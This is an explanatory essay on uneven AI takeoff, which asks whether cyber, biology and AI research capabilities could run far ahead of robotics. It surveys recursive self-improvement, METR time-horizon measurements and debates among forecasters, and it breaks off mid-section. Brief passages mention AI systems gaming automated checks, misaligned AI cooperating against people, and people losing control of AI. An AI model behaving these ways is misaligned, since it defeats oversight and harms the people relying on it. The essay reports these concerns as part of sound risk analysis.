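# Uneven AI takeoff: whether cyber, biology and AI research could run far ahead of robotics

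## The claim and the terms it uses

Uneven AI takeoff is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) far exceeds human ability in some kinds of work while remaining well below it in others. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, in one field or in all. Cyber attack, biology, robotics and AI research are treated here as capability domains, meaning fields of tasks in which researchers can measure a system's ability separately. AI research is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, and the companies that do it usually call it AI R&D. A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or if the system acted against its operators' wishes. The concern is that such capabilities may arrive in some domains long before robots can reliably do simple physical tasks such as clearing a table.

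Some unevenness is already plain. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. At the end of that year general-purpose AI still could not do useful housework through a robot, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote and which appeared in February 2026. Researchers call such a profile of abilities "jagged". The scenario goes a good deal further than jaggedness, and it bundles together three claims:

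1. Capability domains mature at different rates.
2. Cyber and biology are, or soon will be, far ahead of robotics.
3. AI research could improve AI through software alone, without robots or new factories.

Any of these could hold while the others fail. Cyber could be far ahead of robotics even if every domain improved at the same pace, because it started ahead. Cyber might have a long lead over robotics while biology has none. Automated AI research might stall on existing chips, and AI could still become dangerous in cyber attack through human research and bigger data centres. Or AI research might accelerate sharply and speed up robotics too, leaving only a brief lead over robotics. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* similarly argues that AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work, because building the machinery it would need is relatively straightforward.

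### How developers build and run a model

A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. A verifiable task is one whose result a developer can check quickly, cheaply and automatically.

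Running a finished model is called inference, and every run uses chip time. Many recent models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results in mathematics, coding and science but uses more chip time per question. Compute means the computing hardware and running time that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test new ideas. A chip busy with one of these jobs is unavailable for the others, so a company that wants more automated researchers and more experiments has to divide its chips between them.

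An agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser and a way to run code, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Where a chatbot might suggest how to fix a program, an agent edits the program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress that improve AI systems. Hardware advances increase the quality and quantity of chips. Software advances improve everything else: algorithms, code, training data and the way a laboratory organises its research. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method lets a company run the same assistant on half of its existing chips, software efficiency has doubled. A laboratory can use an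 improved model in its next round of research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### Level, rate and arrival

"Far ahead" can mean a higher level today, a faster rate of improvement, or earlier arrival at a level that matters for harm. Two rivers rising after heavy rain show how these can differ. The northern river stands at 4 metres and rises 5 centimetres an hour, while the southern river stands at 2 metres and rises 10 centimetres an hour. Which town floods first also depends on the height of each river's banks. If the northern banks are 6 metres high, the northern river overflows after 40 hours. If the southern banks are 5 metres high, the southern river overflows after 30 hours, when its water is still half a metre lower than the northern river's. If they are 7 metres high, it takes 50 hours, so the northern river floods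 first even though it rises more slowly.

No single measure covers every capability domain. The closest is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks on which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reports a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system can work unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most paid work and are scored automatically, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

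The doubling time is how long a measure such as the time horizon takes to double. Chan and colleagues put it at roughly seven months in the early data and about three months since 2024. METR's headline figures come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels. That pattern fits the claim of a lead better than the claim of different rates. It also lets us convert a gap in level into a delay. A hundredfold gap in time horizon is between six and seven doublings, so if both domains had a doubling time of four months, the trailing one would stay a little over two years behind for as long as the trends held.

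Arrival depends on what people can do with a system as well as on what it does alone. Testers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI help than with ordinary tools such as web search. For example, some studies in the *International AI Safety Report* suggest that programmers with an AI assistant finish certain tasks 20 to 30% faster than programmers without one. How much an uplift matters depends on how close people already were to being able to do harm, so a small uplift could matter more than a large one.

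A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. In practice, nobody observes the exact point at which a model reaches a threshold. Several developers released models with additional safeguards that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, which is a weaker finding than showing that they would.

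### Good, Moravec and recursive self-improvement

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described how machines might improve machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which circulated as a draft in 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

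Good's definition covers only intellectual work, so a machine could meet it without being able to walk across a room. But Good pictured the machine as a large and expensive piece of hardware, which he estimated would cost perhaps ten dollars per artificial neuron. He thought it could improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment", which someone would have to make.

Two decades later, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, illustrates it with two tasks. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people struggle to do in their heads. They did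 not match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which people do effortlessly, until the 2010s. Moravec argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract thought for perhaps 100,000. In his view, the older skills feel easy because they are highly refined, while reasoning feels hard mostly because people are bad at it.

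The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. His January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, points out that nobody has tested it against a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting and leave them out, so the remaining tasks seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Recognising objects in images was a standard example of the paradox until performance improved sharply around 2012. Narayanan warns that robotics could see an equally sudden breakthrough, and that the paradox gives people false comfort about that possibility.

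The objection seriously weakens the paradox as a forecasting rule. The observed gap between reasoning and movement remains, since a gap can be real without a law of nature causing it. But anyone who predicts a long robotics lag needs evidence about robots rather than an appeal to the age of the motor cortex.

The term recursive self-improvement came later. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits it to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. It means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, presents Good's idea in much this form: machines that had made themselves smarter would find further ways to improve, and so on. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where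 people still do nearly all the work, cases where the AI builds an entirely new system without changing its own files, and cases where the gains soon fade. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and the open question is how strong the loop can become.

The word "self" can still cause confusion. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the self is and argues that getting better at automatically graded tasks does not give a system everything it would need to direct its own development. Research at a laboratory includes choosing questions, abandoning bad ideas and writing code, and an AI might improve one of these without improving the others.

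### Why robots mattered, and how software could do without them

Early models of an intelligence explosion relied on improvements in hardware. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Moravec in 1999 and 2003, wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more computing power per chip. AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI, which then designs better chips. But making the chips also requires a factory, machine tools, a power supply and people to build and maintain them. However quickly AI designs a chip, the pace of construction work limits the loop, and taking people out of it entirely would require robots that can do that work. A long lag in robotics would therefore slow takeoff, so anyone who expected capable robots to be decades away had a reason to expect a slow takeoff too.

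A loop that runs through software needs none of this. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 copies of an AI system that does research as well as a human expert. If the copies find a way to run the same system on half the compute, the company can run 2,000 of them on the same chips, and they can look for the next saving. Software advances might also make each copy more able. Chan and colleagues call the extreme case a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research would fit years of AI progress into months or less without additional hardware.

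Robots would still matter afterwards. Chan and colleagues note that the resulting systems could be superhuman in some fields of science but still poor at handling physical objects. Even if AI were superhuman at everything, they write, laboratory experiments and supply chains could hold back new technology. They also say that AI might speed up robotics until robots could automate chip production, which would add the hardware loop. *The industrial explosion*, an essay about robots that build more robots, also has the physical loop starting later than the other, and running more slowly.

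Whether the software loop speeds up or slows down depends largely on the returns to research effort, written *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles twice, *r* is 2. If it rises by about 41%, which is half a doubling, *r* is 0.5. Once AI does all the research, higher efficiency also means more AI researchers. Provided nothing else runs short, each doubling then comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and takes longer if *r* is below 1.

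Even with many automated researchers, AI research may well run short of the compute needed to test their ideas. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are poor substitutes and the scarcer one limits output. For example, a bakery with a single oven gains little from a tenth baker. In AI research, the automated researchers are like the bakers and the compute is like the oven.

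Each round of the loop also takes time. Ord calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. Training runs can currently take three months or more, so a laboratory that trained every successor from scratch in that way could complete at most four rounds a year, however good its researchers were. It could go faster by improving an existing model through post-training, or by finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ord shows mathematically that capability can grow to infinity in a finite time, as some growth models imply, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

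## The main views and where they part

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI is uneven today, but people disagree about what will set the pace of progress. It could depend on how easily AI can check its own work, how many automated researchers a company can run, how many chips the company owns, or how fast AI can learn from the outside world. Alternatively, a general ability could improve performance in every domain at once. Each view implies a different kind of takeoff, though many people hold more than one.

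### Digital work comes first

Chan and colleagues wrote their September 2026 paper mainly as a warning. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. If that triggered an intelligence explosion, dangerous capabilities could develop faster than society could adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and whoever had the best systems could escape the usual checks on power. They urge governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways of steering and constraining it, and to prepare for the effects.

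The paper lists four obstacles that could prevent an explosion: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take time no matter who manages them.

The paper presents uneven progress as a reason for some hope. AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as cyber and mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. The argument for expecting this order is that models can learn quickly from verifiable tasks in maths and programming, whereas advances in biology may have to wait for slower, noisier or more expensive real-world results. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so companies may well automate it before most other work.

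If this is right, the danger will at first be concentrated in a few fields, which helps anyone deciding what to test and defend. But the extra time doesn't help every defender equally. Cyber attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both, although organisations may still be slow to act. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to make each dose of vaccine, ship it and give it to a patient. A long robotics lag would leave that work to people, which could weaken the defence against a biological danger even as the lag postpones some others.

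### AI research speeds itself up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from an AI system that could replace any remote researcher or engineer at a leading AI company. Training such a system takes far more compute than running one copy, so the chips that trained it could then run an enormous number of copies. Eth and Davidson expect the copies' combined output to match that of millions of top researchers. Progress would be much faster than today's, but it might not keep accelerating without new chips.

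Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, it has found a way to run on half the compute, so the same chips can now run two researchers. The pace of later doublings depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Eth and Davidson don't expect that to happen, since physical limits would eventually slow progress, but they think those limits could be a long way off.

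The returns to research effort, *r*, measure this balance, and most of the estimates Eth and Davidson cite are above 1, with wide uncertainty. If *r* were 0.7, each doubling of AI software would take longer than the last, but the software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year if the first doubling took a month.

They take the limits on experiments and training time seriously, but reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training need in the past, so researchers might keep shortening both. In practice, companies would also keep buying chips, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely than the fixed-hardware model implies.

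The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects such a loop soon. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that the loop will start in 2 to 10 years and that the resulting models will make today's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's authors, said in November 2026 that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects progress then to speed up a lot, and weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear. AI's clumsiness in the physical world would presumably be temporary too.

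The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved to a similar view during 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as moderately bearish in the short term. Companies were teaching models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, which seemed odd to him if a system that learned like a person was close. By 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thought AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

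AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the field's most famous open problems. Toby Ord has objected that AI is automating proof and shows little sign of producing profound new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly care whether a new method works and can get far by persistently trying many ideas.

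A critic, Cindy Wu, answered that someone first has to define what "works" means in a way that a model can't game, and that this is most of the job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points to existing measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and to possible ones, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Predicting unseen text is a good measure of pre-training, but it is much less clear that a handful of such scores would capture everything people want from a better AI system.

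### Compute sets the pace

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who previously worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, doubts that the software loop would go very far. He debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast published on 27 November. What Erdil called a "software-only singularity" would require the loop to run through many orders of magnitude before fizzling out, enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident in that, and gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

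The case for a compute limit is strongest if small experiments are a poor guide to what works in the largest models, because useful experiments would then have to grow along with the systems they are meant to improve. Better algorithms would not solve this on their own, as Chan and colleagues point out, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion. The historical record is also hard to interpret. Software improved while companies were rapidly adding compute, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better ideas may have depended on the extra chips. The transformer, for example, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high levels of compute but relatively small ones at low levels.

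One view is that self-improvement is real but will stay modest. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert expects superhuman coding assistants to bring at least a year of rapid progress, but he does not accept that language models can then keep accelerating progress on their own.

Epoch AI has no official position on this. Its estimates of *r* are among the main evidence for Forethought's side. Erdil and Barnett, both former Epoch researchers, recorded a podcast at Epoch about their contrasting timelines.

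Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is late by the standards of this debate, but the forecast in a 2025 interview that he and Tamay Besiroglu gave to Patel was later still, with human-level AI another three decades away. He is fairly optimistic about robots, and expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. So someone can doubt the software loop without expecting a long robotics lag. If chips and data hold back AI's progress in digital work, robotics has less of a gap to close.

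### Learning from the real world takes time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the outside world limits AI's speed in most domains. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compares AI's likely impact to that of the industrial revolution. He says the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

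In April 2025, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went through the argument point by point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan claimed that an agent that books travel, for example, has to learn to handle the unusual cases that come up in real use, and that much of this learning has to happen inside organisations doing real tasks. In his view, developers must wait for the data, and customers don't like being test subjects.

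Cotra asked what would happen if skills transferred from areas where data is plentiful, such as games, code and simulations. For example, a model trained on ten million rounds of video games might then need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that transfer on this scale would be strong evidence against a speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations. But he suspected that better reasoning would not make up for a poor grasp of context. He played rock-paper-scissors with new models, let them go first, and won every time. When he asked why, a model's explanation might be that he was good at reading robot minds, even though he had seen its move before choosing his own.

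He added that mistakes matter more in some domains than in others. An agent that writes a research report can be useful despite its errors, but one that spends your money has to be reliable. Cotra thought the gap might close quickly, because unreliability could come from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. An AI that gained those might not need huge amounts of data for each job. Narayanan accepted that a long delay was likely but not logically necessary. He would find it very convincing if a small team built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell, but he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute alone would produce one.

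They also differed over which event to watch for. It may take decades for AI to replace the last job, since the most cautious hospitals and law firms will hold out. Cotra cared more about the first disaster, because people who misuse AI don't wait for regulators or nervous customers. She worried most that companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, and the rest of the world would see little change until a few years of progress arrived at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected much of the learning to require deployment. He predicted that the effects outside the companies would be gradual, whatever happened inside them.

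Narayanan expected danger to grow continuously, partly by default and partly because researchers can choose to measure it well, so defences could improve against weak systems before strong ones appeared. Cotra replied that misaligned AI systems might cooperate against people, in which case AI defenders couldn't be relied on to stop AI attackers. Narayanan said he would accept that some level of capability was too dangerous to build if, for example, cyber attackers gained on defenders as AI improved. He saw no evidence of this at the time, and suggested repeating the Cyber Grand Challenge, a US government contest that pitted automated attack and defence systems against each other and ended in 2016.

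Narayanan was less comfortable about pandemics, where he thought the world was badly prepared even without AI. Cotra asked what should happen if a trial unexpectedly showed that AI could already help untrained students make a deadly virus. He said he would rather tighten controls on materials than stop AI development. When pressed, he said some form of pause could be justified if the evidence were compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers.

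Cotra then proposed a test, which was whether outsiders who could see inside the AI companies would find AI systems running teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this finding would substantially change his views, and both supported rules that would let outsiders see such activity. METR provided some of that evidence in November 2026, when it reported on AI's contribution to research at Anthropic after three months inside the company, although Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

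Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much research it hands to its AI, but they did not change Narayanan's view. He argued that delegating tasks is far from automating them, and even further from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, and people to remain a bottleneck because they will do the hard-to-define work in between. This is consistent with what he told Cotra, since her test involved broad authority across a company and the figures covered research tasks. A rising share of delegated work will therefore not settle their disagreement.

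A speed limit on useful products might also do little to reduce danger. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained why a system trained entirely in a data centre could still have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it, even if it lacked practical skills such as planning a wedding. Narayanan's argument is most persuasive for work that depends on local knowledge and careful customers, and weaker for domains where a developer can build a realistic test on a computer.

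### One general ability lifts every domain

Another objection to uneven takeoff is that intelligence is general, so any lead will be small or temporary. Patel gives two examples. Researchers designed the transformer to beat the best translation systems, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and those methods are now useful in many other domains. Patel therefore expects narrow progress in AI research to produce progress everywhere else.

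Cotra expects something similar for robots. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI would probably beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Such systems could direct people to build robots for them, and might be running chip factories within another year or two. She thinks robotics is already progressing quickly for the same reasons as other AI: large models, lots of data and learning by imitation.

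In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan asked where this levelling would come from, since models that reason well about questions with clear answers seemed to be making AI more uneven. Cotra thought it might come suddenly, because the companies are aiming for a general system and have little reason to perfect each skill along the way.

In Patel's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos, yet it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. AI can therefore improve in every domain while the gaps between domains stay just as wide. Generality would shorten a lead only if progress in the leading domain helped the trailing one catch up, or if all domains advanced so fast that the lead lasted a few months.

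### Which views fit together

Digital domains can advance before robotics, and AI research, which is mostly digital, can also speed itself up. A paper by Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, leaves both possibilities open. The combination is more worrying than a digital lead alone, because acceleration could use up the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Suppose robotics is four years behind at today's pace. If AI research made progress ten times faster in every domain, the lag would shrink to about five months. If it sped up only digital work, the lag would grow, and AI could become extremely capable at cyber attack while robots improved at their old pace.

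A shortage of compute is also compatible with a digital lead, because it limits overall progress but doesn't determine which domains progress most. Narayanan's speed limit is compatible with one too, since it should be tightest where data is scarce and mistakes are expensive, as they often are with robots. Patel believes in one general ability and also that automated AI research would transform everything else. The first belief supports the second, but it conflicts with a lasting digital lead.

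The views differ most on whether the software loop can keep accelerating on existing chips, but Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo did not consider the gap between their probabilities huge. They agreed that either probability is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

Other disagreements have been harder to resolve. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change look at the past century or so, when the richest economies grew about 2% a year through electricity, television and the internet, while people who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth itself speeding up. The first group says enthusiasts always think the latest invention is special, and the second says sceptics always assume there will be a bottleneck. Such general arguments rarely change minds, so it helps to break the dispute into narrower questions that evidence can help answer.

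1. Are the differences in rate real and lasting? If training methods that now work mainly on verifiable tasks spread to other work, the slower domains could speed up.
2. Do high scores mean a real ability to do harm? A model can do well on tests and still fail against a defended network or in a laboratory. If so, a large measured lead could overstate the danger.
3. Does research effort pay enough to accelerate? That depends on whether *r* is above 1 once AI does the research, and for how long it stays there.
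4. Does compute bind? Much depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models.
5. Do software gains carry over to physical work? If they do, robots could catch up soon after AI research takes off. If robots need years of experience in the real world, AI could be superhuman on a computer for a long time before it is much use in a kitchen.

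## Why some capabilities advance faster than others

AI's lead in digital domains will last only if something keeps holding the slower domains back. The five most commonly cited causes are whether AI can learn a task by trial and error, how much data exists, how quickly and cheaply results come back, how much harm a mistake does, and how much companies spend. How long the lead lasts depends on which cause dominates, because a company can move money into robotics within a year, but nobody can make cells grow a hundred times faster.

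### What makes a domain easy to improve

The best-supported cause is that reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose answers software can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The developer can repeat this on thousands of problems without paying anyone to read the answers. The method fails if the model never succeeds, because there is nothing to reward. It also fails if wrong answers can easily pass the check, because the model may learn to produce them.

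Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress. On three of them, progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not been training for such conditions. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

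Agents can now do very large jobs when the results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software engineering projects that would take people months or years, including a compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Results are weaker on tasks that take judgment to grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work within a year.

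The supply of data matters because pre-training needs so many examples. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, often with tests and a history of every change. Almost nobody has recorded the forces a cook's fingers apply when peeling a potato. *The industrial explosion* gives this as one reason to expect AI to automate cognitive work first, since companies already have documents and meeting notes, but data on physical work is expensive to gather. Biology falls in between. Scientists publish their results, but much of the skill of getting an experiment to work is never written down.

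Even a clear result is of little use for training if it takes too long to arrive. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher pointed out that proving a new drug effective can take months or years of laboratory work. An agent whose code takes a minute to test could make more than 1,000 attempts in a day, and a company can run thousands of agents at once. Month-long experiments run one after another allow only 12 attempts a year, and running more at once means buying equipment and hiring people. Realistic simulations could close part of this gap.

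When mistakes cause damage, developers are less willing to let a system practise, and the system must be more reliable before it is useful. Suppose an agent finds a certain flaw in a program on half of its attempts. Five independent attempts would find it 97% of the time, and a quick check would discard the failures. Now suppose a robot gets each movement right 99% of the time, and any mistake breaks something. It would finish a job of 100 movements only 37% of the time. But cyber has this advantage only while failure is harmless, because one bad attempt on a live network could alert the defenders.

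Money can ease most of these problems, since it buys data, equipment and chips. Greg Burnham notes in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that developers are investing heavily in specialised training environments for particular industries. But spending partly depends on the other causes, because companies prefer domains where progress comes quickly. It is therefore hard to know how far robotics would catch up if it received more money.

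The table below gives each domain a rough score on each condition, where "good" means the condition favours fast progress. The scores are judgments rather than measurements. Adding them up would be misleading, because one poor condition can hold back a domain that does well on all the others.

| Domain | Checkable results | Data | Fast, cheap feedback | Cheap failure | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
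| Cyber | Good | Good | Good | Good in tests, poor on live networks | Good |
| Biology | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
| Robotics | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| AI research | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good |

AI research gets mixed scores because it includes very different jobs. A program can detect that a training run has crashed, but it can't tell whether a research direction will matter in two years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where coding agents speed up the company's researchers and where they still do badly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. Both jobs are entirely digital, so being digital is not enough to make a task easy for agents.

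### METR's comparison across domains in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, was the first broad comparison of how fast AI improves in different domains. It found smaller differences than these causes suggest. METR had based its earlier trend entirely on software and research tasks and wanted to know whether those tasks were unusual.

It used nine existing benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It ran almost no new experiments. The tasks included solving programming and competition mathematics problems, answering questions about science and videos, operating a computer through its screen, and driving.

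The method assumes that a model's odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. METR fitted a curve to the scores and read off the time horizon, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Some benchmarks had only one overall score per model, so METR assumed the curve fell as steeply as the average for its own tasks, on which each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if its longer tasks were hardly any harder. Videos were one such case, since people can skip through an hour of footage to find what they need, and models did not do much worse on long videos than on short ones.

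In programming, mathematics and science questions, models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, and METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind those fields. Misplaced mouse clicks were part of the problem. They occurred in more than 75% of a sample of failures on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, often after the model had made a sound plan.

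Driving improved slowly by comparison, with the length of task the software could handle doubling about every 20 months in METR's analysis of records from Tesla drivers. METR counted an hour on the road without the human driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. Tesla may be a poor guide to the best self-driving systems, because METR thought Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead but could not get the data it needed. Drivers may also have used the software mainly on roads they expected it to handle.

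Apart from driving, the domains improved at broadly similar rates, and METR found none where progress was clearly slower than exponential. Driving was by far the slowest, and it was the only domain measured with data from real activity instead of a benchmark. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may prefer to build them in domains where they expect progress soon. The comparison therefore left out most of the work that slow feedback and expensive mistakes would hold back. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate.

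### What later measurements add

The software trend has continued. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, the doubling time over the whole record barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. Within months the best models were too good for that set as well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A harder set followed in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

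Computer use also improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores cannot show whether computer use has caught up with programming, because the benchmark has changed and the scores don't measure time horizons.

The gap between tests and real work may be as large as the gap between domains. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Either gap is about five doublings, close to what METR found between programming and computer use. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam's benchmark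 figures are converted from a general index of ability. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, as Newsroom America notes.

A domain can have very different time horizons depending on how tidy its tasks are. In a comparison between a clean cyber test and a robot in a cluttered kitchen, part of cyber's apparent lead would therefore come from the test.

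### Where AI has sped up discovery

Another approach is to look at what people and AI systems have discovered, rather than at test scores. In August 2026 METR collected all the public data it could find on software vulnerabilities, mathematics and the optimisation of algorithms, and looked for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR's staff audited the results but warned that some mistakes probably remained.

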